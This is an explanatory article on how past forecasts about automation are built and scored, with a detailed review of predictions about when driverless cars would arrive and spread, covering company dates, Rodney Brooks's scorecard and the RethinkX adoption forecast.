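# How past forecasts about automation, accidents and jobs turned out

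## How a forecast about automation is built and scored

Automation means using machines for work that people used to do. Since the 1960s, companies, government agencies, consultants and academics have published forecasts of it. Some give the year when a machine, such as a driverless car, will work. Others estimate the effects, such as crashes avoided or jobs lost. Investors use these forecasts to choose where to put their money, regulators to decide whether to require a device, and students to decide which trades look safe. For cars, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) lists business planning, research priorities and strategy as reasons to want a good estimate.

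Past forecasts should help show how far to trust new ones, but they are hard to check. For the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little, as he reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Forecasters had often worded their claims too vaguely to judge, had seldom said how confident they were, and had given no simple alternative forecast for comparison. Sometimes the data needed to check a forecast was missing.

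### Four links

A forecast of what automation will do to a country usually joins four estimates, even when its author writes down only the last:

- The arrival date is the date by which the technology will work or be on sale.
- The adoption share is the part of all cars, miles, tasks or firms that use it at a given date.
- The effect per unit is the change it makes where people use it, such as injury crashes avoided per million miles.
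- The total effect is the change across the whole country or economy.

A simple multiplication connects them:

total effect = size of the problem × share the machine can address × effect per unit × adoption share

Suppose a country has 100,000 injury crashes a year, and 30% of them are rear-end collisions. A braking device prevents 40% of rear-end collisions in cars that have it, and 25% of cars do. The device then prevents 100,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3,000 crashes a year. This result also depends on the arrival date, because adoption can't begin until the device goes on sale. If adoption grows by five percentage points a year and the device goes on sale three years late, only 10% of cars have it instead of 25%, and it prevents 1,200 crashes.

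A forecaster who expected half of all cars to carry a device half as effective would also predict 3,000 fewer crashes (100,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50). The total is right, but two of the numbers behind it are each wrong by a factor of two. The mistake shows up once every car has the device, when this forecaster expects 6,000 fewer crashes and the true figure is 12,000.

A correct total is weak evidence that a forecaster understood the process, because large errors in the parts of a forecast can cancel out. In *Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2005) checked the projections that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had made since 1982. Ten to thirteen years out, projected energy use was off by only about 4% on average. But energy use is the size of the economy times the energy used per dollar of output, and for projections of ten years or more,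 each of those was off by more than 15%, in opposite directions. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, which covers 1982 to 2003, reports that large errors in sectors such as homes, factories and transport also cancelled out, leaving a small error in the total.

The formula can be wrong because it treats the links as independent. If the most careful drivers buy the braking device first, the cars that have it are the least likely to need it, and the real saving is smaller than the calculated one.

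Effect per unit is also the hardest link to check, since it compares what happened with what would have happened without the machine. National totals alone are very weak evidence of this effect, because crashes also fall when people drive less and payrolls also shrink in recessions. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for Open Philanthropy of forecasts made between the 1960s and 2000, excluded every causal forecast ("because of X, Y will happen") as unverifiable. That seems too strict for automation, where researchers can often compare the same car model with and without a device, or similar firms with and without robots.

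### What has to arrive: the levels of driving automation

A forecast of when a "self-driving car" will arrive is meaningful only if it specifies what the car must do. The usual standard is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' standards body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, even if the car helps. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety without help from anyone inside, but works only within limits, such as one city or fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and as of January 2026 no company claimed to have reached it. A driverless car, meaning one with no human driver on board or in control, is a Level 4 car.

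SAE's levels of driving automation exclude automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control because these systems act only briefly. In everyday language they still count as driver assistance, which covers any device that acts on the car while a human drives and remains responsible. SAE uses "Driver Assistance" more narrowly, as its label for Level 1.

### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives one date or one number. Hardly any come true in the exact year, so a scorer needs a margin. Mullins allowed 30% of the forecast's time span on either side, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. For a range, Mullins used the forecaster's own bounds. This rewards vagueness, because a range of 5% to 60% of jobs is almost impossible to miss but of little use. The width of a range therefore matters as much as whether the outcome fell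 inside it.

One outcome can hardly refute a probability. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance expects it not to happen three times in ten, so only a batch of such forecasts can show whether the person forecasts well. Mullins avoided this problem by counting 60% or more as "will happen" and 40% or less as "will not", and by dropping everything in between. This shortcut is workable, but it treats a forecast of 60% the same as one of 99%.

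Consultants often publish scenarios, such as slow and fast automation, without assigning probabilities to them. If the outcome falls outside the range they cover, the set has failed. If it falls inside, the consultants deserve little credit unless they named one scenario as their central case, which a scorer can treat as a point forecast.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. Many safety forecasts are conditional, predicting how many lives will be saved "once every car has the device". The EIA describes its energy projections as "not statements of what will happen but of what may happen" under its assumptions about such things as oil prices and growth. A scorer can't judge a conditional forecast as a whole until the condition is met, but can test parts of it sooner, for example by measuring whether the device works in the cars that already have it.

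Some forecasts say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dozens of forecasts on 1 January 2018, some in this form and others saying "by" a year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) is his eighth annual public review of them. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated year, so someone who said "not before 2100" about everything would look right for decades. Brooks judges his own forecasts more strictly. He forecast that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in the third quarter of 2025 was 10.5%, and even that was raised by buyers hurrying to claim an expiring tax credit. The forecast will almost certainly hold, but Brooks rightly calls himself "an extreme optimist" on this point.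 Mullins's collection contained no "no earlier than" forecasts, so its results don't show how accurate sceptics' forecasts are.

### Verdicts and delays

Five verdicts cover all these cases. The examples in the table use an invented 2010 forecast that robots would do half of all warehouse picking (fetching ordered goods from shelves) by 2020.

| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The event happened by the stated date or inside the stated range, or the number reached the forecast level | Robots do half the picking in 2019 |
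| Near miss | The event fell outside, but by no more than 30% of the time span; or the number was within 30% of the forecast | Robots reach half in 2022, or do 40% of the picking in 2020 |
| Missed | The outcome was further off than that | Robots reach half in 2026, or never |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead | The same forecast, for 2035 |
| Cannot be scored | The wording is too vague, the data is missing, or the condition never came about | "Robots will soon transform picking" |

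Mullins counted every forecast inside the 30% margin as a success, while this scheme scores a forecast as "met" only if it came true as stated. If the date passes without the event, the forecast is scored "missed", which changes to "near miss" only if the event later happens within the margin. The 30% figure is a convention. Mullins tried margins from zero to 100% and found that the main comparison, with random guessing, was fairly stable until the margin moved by about 20 points either way.

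The delay factor measures how late an event was, which a verdict doesn't show. It is the time the event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed. If someone in 2010 expected a machine within four years and it took ten, the delay factor is 2.5. For an event that still hasn't happened, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum, so a four-year forecast from 2016 that had not come true by 2026 has a delay factor of at least 2.5. Short forecasts easily produce large factors, such as 3 for an event that was expected within one year and took three, so it helps to give the number of years as well.

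Mullins measured lateness as the difference in years between the forecast date and the actual date, and concluded that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But this difference exists only for events that have happened, and the calculation could use only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample. It left out forecasts of events that never happened, which presumably include the most over-optimistic ones.

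### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasters state probabilities, calibration is a better test than a verdict of right or wrong. It measures how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur.

The Brier score measures forecast accuracy as the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

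If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and three happen, each of those three adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the other seven adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is the average, (0.03 + 5.67) / 10 = 0.57, which is far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Saying 30% each time would have scored (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

No other constant answer does better. If events happen 30% of the time and the forecaster always says *p*, the average score is (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21. This is lowest when *p* is 0.3, so an honest estimate scores better than an exaggerated or overly cautious one. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a test that forecasters could not game. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) illustrates the score with ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. Brier's scale ran from 0 to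 2 because it counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so a constant 30% forecast scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. That forecast was perfectly calibrated but did not distinguish wet occasions from dry ones. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19 on the old scale, or less than 0.10 on the modern one.

Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, as Muehlhauser points out. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will score well. Brier scoring also requires probabilities, which most forecasters of automation have never given.

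### Traps in reading old forecasts

Missed forecasts, such as carmakers' dates for driverless cars, get more attention than dull ones that came true. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few hand-picked successes or failures. A single list of forecasts can supply examples of both. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate the whole list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. The blogger Dan Luu observes that poor predictors promote their next forecasts by citing a few old ones that happened to come true.

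One way to avoid favouring forecasts that came true is to score everything in a document, as Albright did. Another is to choose forecasters for reasons other than their accuracy, as Holden Karnofsky did in *The track record of futurists seems fine* when he picked the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Neither method is complete. Mullins extracted 761 usable forecasts but could check only 435. Scorers also disagree. Karnofsky thought the futurists' record fine, while Luu thinks it "quite bad", according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Forecasters who score their own work may also be lenient. Open Philanthropy acknowledges this problem in its own data, where the person who made a prediction typically scores it.

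Definitions also change. Brooks recalls that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that went wherever its owner told it to with no further human input. Now it mostly means a taxi service whose cars can get help from a remote human. Brooks had forecast that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. He doesn't count it, partly because of the remote helpers and because the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will.

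Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the levels, defined the boundary differently in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A car is Level 3 if a remote worker steers it, and Level 4 if the worker only sends instructions that the car carries out. Brooks can fairly object that this clarification came three years after his forecast, but passengers were riding in cars with nobody at the wheel, so "missed" seems the fairer verdict. The boundary may change again, because the international edition of the same standard, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

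Forecasts can also change what people do. A prediction that a device will save thousands of lives may persuade a regulator to require it, and a prediction that a trade will vanish may deter young people from entering it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and it makes a wrong forecast easy to excuse. A forecaster who claims that a prediction failed only because people acted on it needs evidence that they did.

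The most common mistake with job forecasts is to read "at risk" as "lost". Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalls the press and public concluding around 2018 that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. People misread the much-repeated figure of 47% of US jobs at high risk in the same way. Such figures usually rest on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. In the formula, exposure is only the share of work the machine can address. Say a country has 10 million jobs and machines could in principle do the work of 4 million of them. If a tenth of employers buy the machines, and the machines take over half of the exposed work where they are in use, the work displaced is equivalent to 10 million × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 200,000 jobs, before counting any new ones.

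## Forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive and how fast they would spread

Companies and researchers have been predicting when self-driving cars would arrive for decades, which makes these cars a good test of forecasts of arrival dates and adoption shares. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors exhibited a model landscape with self-driving cars on its highways. In 2016 the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore said that at every point in the previous fifty years, somebody had predicted that driverless cars were about twenty years away.

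### What forecasters expected

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, collected forecast dates for driverless cars by searching three databases of academic journals for articles published between January 1990 and September 2022, and a fourth database for reports from government agencies and research organisations. They found 2,421 items, read 633 in full, and identified 100 with a forecast for passenger cars in the United States or worldwide. Most of these only repeated someone else's forecast, so they traced each one to its origin and removed duplicates to avoid counting a much-cited guess many times.

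This left 67 original timelines from 43 sources. Six, made between 1967 and 1997, were about automated highways, where equipment built into the road would help control the cars. Those forecasters thought the technology would be ready within about ten years and on the market in 24 to 35 years. The US Department of Transportation shifted its focus to smarter cars in 1997, and automated highways never came into use. Of the other 61, 8 were about when self-driving technology would work, 27 about when people could buy or use it, and 26 about its share of the market.

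For companies' own forecasts, the team searched newspapers and press releases from January 2010 to September 2022 and found 36.

| Who made the forecast, and about what | Forecasts | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and agencies: the technology works | 8 | 5.5 |
| Researchers and agencies: people can buy or use it | 27 | 6 |
| Companies: cars for private buyers | 20 | 4.5 |
| Companies: taxis and deliveries | 10 | 3.5 |
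| Companies: the technology works | 6 | 1.5 |

Overall, researchers and agencies forecast a median wait of six years, and companies forecast four. The figures for researchers and agencies use the early end of any range. Seven of them also gave a late end for when people could buy or use the cars, and the median of those was ten years. The median wait was 13 years for a car that could drive itself anywhere (Level 5) and five years for a car limited to certain places or conditions (Level 4).

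Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies' forecasts differed from outsiders'. Companies had money at stake, and outsiders lacked current data on the technology and relied on how quickly earlier inventions had spread. The two groups' forecasts were still only about two years apart, and by September 2022 no forecast of mass deployment from either group had come true.

That finding is a little weaker than it sounds. Some of the forecast dates had not yet arrived, and the team marked 23 of the 36 company forecasts as missed. BMW's promise of a self-driving car by 2021 appears twice, and six of the 23 misses are Tesla's. The team appears to have scored at least one of the 23 wrongly. In 2015 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, forecast that self-driving cars would be available in predefined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service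 to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The team classified Fields's forecast as one about cars for private buyers, but its summary of the forecast doesn't mention private ownership.

The company sample is also skewed toward bold forecasts, because newspapers like to report them and a company that declined to name a year has no forecast to include. The team looked for forecasts from all the major developers in the United States, but not exhaustively, and warns of possible bias. The list includes Google's forecasts from 2012 and 2014 but no dated forecast from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and became the leader. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any conditions without human help would never exist.

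### What arrived

Google forecast in 2012 that self-driving cars would be commercially available before 2017. Waymo's Phoenix service came eight years after the forecast, and it was a taxi service. Waymo then spread slowly, and by the end of 2025 it ran in five US cities by Brooks's count (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta). It expanded much faster in 2026. It had announced five more cities for the year but added nine by 1 September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its territory in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

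A driverless car service can have more than one launch date. Waymo first let in only people who had signed up, then on 14 October let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa download the app and ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A forecast of either September or October 2026 for San Diego could therefore be counted as correct.

Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco. Estimates for August 2025 that Brooks cites add up to about 1,800, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). About 357,000 of these are in California, based on the state regulator's September figures in *Waymo's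 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger.

Other companies did worse. General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel.

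In China, the search company Baidu also began carrying paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, starting in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. It reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Most of the forecasts in the review were about the United States, so the Chinese services don't count towards them, but a forecast that driverless taxis would exist somewhere in the world by 2022 would have been correct.

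### The companies' dates

The table below compares well-known company forecasts with what happened. The years come from Agrawal and colleagues. The delay factors count whole calendar years, up to 2026 for events that haven't happened.

| Company | Forecast | What happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | In 2016: driverless cars on sale by 2018 | Not on sale | At least 5 |
| Tesla | In 2017: Level 5 by 2019 | Not achieved | At least 4.5 |
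| Tesla | In 2019: owners' cars work as driverless taxis by 2020 | Small company-run service from 2025 | At least 7 |
| GM (Cruise) | In 2017: commercial launch at scale by 2019 | Small paid service in 2022, closed in 2024 | At least 4.5 |
| Ford | In 2017: Level 4 taxis in production by 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least 2.3 |
| Volvo | In 2017: self-driving on highways by 2021 | Not on sale | At least 2.3 |
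| Mercedes-Benz | In 2018: Level 3 in some models by 2020 | On sale in Germany in 2022 | 2 |
| BMW | In 2016: production of Level 3 to 5 cars by 2021 | Level 3 on sale in Germany in 2024 | 1.6 |
| Honda | In 2017: mass production of Level 3 cars by 2020 | 100 cars leased in Japan from March 2021 | 1.3 |

Honda came closest. Its 2017 forecast for 2020 has a margin of about eleven months under the 30% rule, and the Honda Legend with its Level 3 system reached customers within three months after the deadline, so the date counts as a near miss. The "mass production" part counts as a miss because Honda made only 100 of the cars.

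All three companies that delivered something had aimed at Level 3 or included it in their target. In a Level 3 car the driver may look away but must be ready to take over, and the early German and Japanese systems worked only in slow motorway traffic. This is much easier than driving a passenger across a city with nobody at the wheel. The companies in the table that forecast only Level 4 or 5 have either given up or not yet delivered. Carmakers were therefore late by a factor of two or less where the car could hand control back to a person, and by much more where it couldn't.

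Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the most forecasts and has the largest delay factors. In January 2016 he expected that a Tesla could cross the country with no driver within two or three years. In 2017 he said "true" autonomy was two years away. In 2019 he said the software would be "feature-complete" by the end of the year and that a fleet of owners' cars would be earning money as taxis in 2020. In 2021 he said Level 5 would be ready that same year. For five years he put the remaining wait at one or two years, although an accurate estimate would have shrunk as time passed. A list of his forecasts would have shown this pattern by 2019.

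Musk's forecasts were no more accurate when they covered shorter periods and fewer cars. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk said that it would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November that the fleet would double, which meant about 60. He also wanted the service to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them, according to Brooks (2026) in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In mid-2026, Brooks still found a person either inside every Tesla taxi or following it in a chase car. A car with only a chase car behind it may count as driverless, but there is no sign yet of a fleet of owners' cars earning money by themselves.

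Waymo has a better record with short-range promises. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would. It then promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and added those and four more. These promises were easier to keep than the carmakers' promises of 2016 and 2017 because Waymo only had to extend a working service, which is easier to predict than inventing one.

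### Forecasts that have fallen due since 2022

Eight of the company forecasts in the review came due between its cut-off in September 2022 and the end of 2025.

- **Intel** forecast in 2012 that driverless cars would be commercially available in 2022. The team listed this under private cars, and on that reading Intel missed. If a taxi ride counts, Waymo made it come true two years early.
- **Motional**, a joint venture of Hyundai and the car-parts maker Aptiv, planned in 2020 to offer self-driving taxis through the ride-hailing company Lyft in major US cities by 2023. It got as far as rides with safety drivers in Las Vegas. In 2024 it paused its service and put off going driverless until 2026. Missed.
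- **Pony.ai**, a Chinese-American developer, said in 2021 that it would have cars built to automotive production standards in 2023. Mass production began in 2025, so this is a miss with a delay factor of 2.
- **Aurora** is harder to score. In 2019 its chief executive, Chris Urmson, expected self-driving cars to be on the road in numbers by 2024. Agrawal and colleagues give the number as potentially thousands, but the headline of the article they cite has hundreds. Waymo alone had hundreds in 2024, so "hundreds" is met. "Thousands" came about a year late, which is a near miss. Aurora's own cars played no part in this, because it had turned to trucks.
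- **Nissan** forecast in 2016 that driverless cars would be commercially available in 2025. Nissan sold none. Missed, though a forecast nine years ahead has a margin of 2.7 years, so the verdict would change to a near miss if the cars arrived by late 2028.
- **Renault-Nissan**, working with Microsoft, forecast in 2017 that driverless taxis would be available in 2025. They were, in several US and Chinese cities, but from other companies. Met as a forecast about the world and missed as a plan.
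- **Honda** expected in 2017 to have "production-ready" Level 4 cars in 2025. None went on sale. Missed, with a margin that runs to spring 2028.
- **Continental**, a German parts maker, forecast in 2016 that automated cars would be available on controlled-access highways by 2025. The team's term covers Level 3 and above, and the Mercedes and BMW systems qualify. By the end of 2025 Waymo was also carrying some passengers on freeways, though it stopped for a time in May 2026 after a number of safety incidents. Met.

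Forecasters were better at predicting what some company in the industry would do than what their own company would do. Fields, Urmson and Continental were roughly right about the industry, but Ford and Aurora, two of the three companies involved, never ran a driverless taxi service. A reader in 2017 would have learned something from these forecasts about when the first driverless taxis would appear, but very little about which companies would run them.

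Only four of the 36 forecasts have not yet come due. Uber, Hyundai and GM named 2030. The fourth, from Zoox, is the only pessimistic one in the list. In 2022 Zoox said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away, but about three years later it was carrying members of the public in Las Vegas. If Zoox meant the kind of taxi service it now runs, it overestimated the wait by a factor of about seven, the opposite of Tesla's error. Zoox may have meant something more general, such as cars that can drive anywhere.

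### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks's list of predictions from 1 January 2018 has a reputation for accuracy. Of its 18 entries about cars, 17 have no latest date, so they can fail only by coming true too soon. The other entry predicted that cities would ban human drivers from a district no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. It is the only one that could prove too optimistic, and it is on course to do so. Brooks now says the 2031 half is in "grave danger" because no city except perhaps Singapore has given the ban any thought.

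A "no earlier than" forecast shows skill when the event follows soon after the date. Brooks said that driverless taxis would not be running in ten major US cities before 2025. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 and passed ten in 2026, so the date Brooks gave was about a year early in a forecast made seven years ahead. This is clearly the best single forecast in this section, though Brooks also expected the cars to be used with human drivers at other times, which didn't happen. The forecast that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021 was correct but shows little skill, because nobody is close to building one.

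The next milestone is 50 of the 100 biggest cities, forecast for no earlier than 2028. In mid-2026 Brooks called this forecast safe, arguing that Waymo would have ten cities at the end of the year and could not quintuple that in 2027. Waymo already has 14, so it would need to grow about 3.6-fold, which is still very unlikely in one year.

Two of Brooks's forecasts were wrong on a plain reading. One was that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with marked stops like bus stops and limits on weather and hours, would arrive no earlier than 2022. His original list gives that date, but his later scorecards give 2021. Waymo opened its public service in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, before either date. Brooks could argue that suburbs aren't a major city, and he also doesn't count services that rely on remote helpers.

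In the contested forecast from the previous section, Brooks said that a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", would not arrive before 2032, at least fourteen years away. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, after about six years, which gives a delay factor of 0.4.

Brooks's objection about remote helpers fails under the SAE's definitions, as the previous section explained, but two of his others are stronger. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the app chooses where to pick him up and that the car rarely stops outside his house. This differs from an ordinary taxi service. But his list included only two kinds of service, with and without marked stops, and Waymo's is far closer to the second.

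The other defence comes from the text that accompanied the list, in which Brooks wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. At the end of 2025 Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year and had raised $5.6 billion to expand. Judged by profit, the forecast may still be open. But Brooks included the word "profitable" in a table entry about self-parking garages and left it out of the taxi entries. A reader in 2018 would have taken the 2032 entry to mean that people could not get such a ride for fourteen years, but they could get one after six.

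Brooks still did much better than the industry. He keeps a chart of twenty forecasts that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks scores none of them as having come true. He was right that the carmakers' forecasts were far too early, but he expected a limited taxi service later than the more careful developers did, and his forecast proved too late.

### Templeton's London date

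Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's car project, jokingly told a Wired magazine event in London in 2013 that driverless taxis would arrive in the city on 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), Templeton calls the answer "impossibly spot on" and says that three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start. He says he based the date on his real forecasts in 2013.

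Templeton wrote just before the forecast date, and no company had opened a driverless taxi service in London by that date. A service still waiting for regulators does not count as running. Waymo, which plans a London service, was still operating only in American cities on 1 September. *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt 2026) describes the 14 cities as coming "ahead of its international expansion". Under the previous section's rules, the forecast is a miss, but it will become a near miss if a service opens by about 2030, since 30% of thirteen years is almost four years.

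The forecast is still impressive, because an error of a few months or even two years would be small for a prediction made thirteen years ahead. Carmakers that gave target dates in 2016 and 2017, with three or four more years of evidence, typically chose 2020 or 2021. But Templeton's forecast is one date from one talk, and people remember it because it turned out well. His case would be much stronger with a full list of his 2013 forecasts, scored like Brooks's.

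### How fast a new kind of car can spread

Driverless cars would take years to spread even after they went on sale, because old cars stay in use for a long time. *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017) gives figures of about 247 million cars and light trucks in the United States in 2020 and about 18 million new ones bought each year. The average vehicle was 11.5 years old. Even if every new vehicle were driverless, replacing the whole fleet at that rate would take about 13.7 years (247 / 18).

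Suppose instead that driverless cars take over sales gradually, with 10% of sales in their first year, 20% in the second and so on, reaching 100% in the tenth. Over the ten years, people buy 18 million × (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = 18 million × 5.5 = 99 million of them. That is 40% of the fleet, even though every new car sold by then is driverless. Forecasters who treat the share of sales as the share of cars on the road will predict the spread of driverless cars far too early.

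Agrawal and colleagues found 11 forecasts of driverless cars' share of the fleet. Most put it at 10 to 25% by 2030 and more than 50% by 2050, and one put it at 20% by 2028. Ten percent of the fleet is about 25 million cars. Driverless cars would have had to go on general sale at the beginning of 2026 to pass that number by the end of 2030, even on the sales path above, with its rapid start. In mid-2026 Brooks counted only Waymo and Zoox as serious operators of driverless cars in the United States, and neither sells cars to the public. Waymo's 3,600 vehicles are about 0.0015% of the fleet. The 2030 forecasts will miss by a factor of hundreds or thousands unless something extraordinary happens in the next four years.

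Share of the fleet is a misleading measure of adoption for driverless taxis, because they could carry a large share of traffic while being a small share of cars. A private car is parked about 96% of the time, and a taxi that covers ten times as many miles a year can serve far more people. The rate at which people replace their cars would then no longer be a hard limit on adoption, because they could take driverless taxis and leave their old cars at home.

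How quickly they might do so is usually described with an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as the product gets cheaper and better known, and levels off when few people are left to convert. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

share in year *t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the year in which the share reaches 50%, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. While the share is small, it multiplies by e^*k* each year, so a share that doubles every year at first has a *k* of about 0.69. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 / *k* years, or a little over six years with that *k*.

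The curve fits many past technologies well in hindsight. It is much less useful in advance, because forecasters can estimate *k* only poorly from early data and can't tell from them where the curve will level off. If the product hasn't gone on sale, there are no data, and forecasters also have to guess the starting date. An error in that date shifts the whole curve.

### RethinkX and the 95%

The most extreme well-known adoption forecast came from RethinkX, a think tank founded by the investor James Arbib and the Silicon Valley consultant Tony Seba. In May 2017 they wrote that fleets of electric driverless taxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving driverless cars. They called the change "inevitable".

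The argument has four steps:

1. An electric taxi with no driver, in use 40% of the time instead of 4%, and lasting 500,000 miles, would cost about 16 cents a mile in 2021. A new petrol car would cost 65 cents, and even a paid-off old one would cost 34 cents to run.
2. Travellers would choose almost entirely on cost, and competition would push fares down towards the 16 cents.
3. As people gave up their cars, petrol stations, garages and dealers would close, which would make the remaining private cars dearer and less convenient, so even more people would give them up.
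4. Because each taxi would do the work of many private cars, 26 million of them would be enough, and factories could build that many within the decade.

The fourth step is sound about supply, since Americans normally buy 26 million new cars and light trucks, some of them imported, in less than two years. Its estimate of how many taxis the country would need is more doubtful. Arbib and Seba expected the 26 million taxis to supply 5.7 trillion passenger miles a year. If each taxi drove ten times the 11,300 miles a private car covers in a year, the fleet would drive 2.9 trillion miles and would have to average almost two passengers per mile. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without passengers. At that rate, the taxis would have to average almost four passengers over the remaining miles.

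The weakest step in Arbib and Seba's forecast was the first, which assumed that regulators would approve Level 5 cars for widespread use in 2021, and possibly as early as 2019 in some places. Even at the start of 2026, no company claimed to have a Level 5 car. The report supported its view of the technology partly by quoting Musk's forecast, also wrong, that all Teslas would be fully autonomous by the end of 2017.

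Arbib and Seba's 95% forecast is for 2030, but they also made forecasts for earlier years that can be checked now. They wrote that by 2024 new petrol and diesel cars would no longer be sold and car dealers would cease to exist. Battery-electric cars stayed below 9% of US sales in every quarter of 2024, according to figures Brooks collects, so more than nine in ten new cars still had an engine. Dealers are still in business. Arbib and Seba also expected taxis to overtake private cars in the densest and most expensive cities within the first three years. In its record month in California, Waymo provided about one ride a week for every 110 residents, and most of the state's travel still happens in private cars.

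The 2030 figure is also far out of reach. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides average ten passenger miles each, which is probably generous, the service provides about 260 million passenger miles a year. The US total is at least 4 trillion, so Waymo's share is about 0.0065%. To reach 95% by the end of 2030, driverless taxis' share would have to grow roughly elevenfold every year for four years.

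Counting the ten years only from when regulators approve the cars doesn't help the forecast much. If approval means Level 5, the 2021 date was itself a forecast and has a delay factor of at least 2.3. If it means taxis like Waymo's, Arizona and California approved those years ago, and the adoption curve should be well into its steep part.

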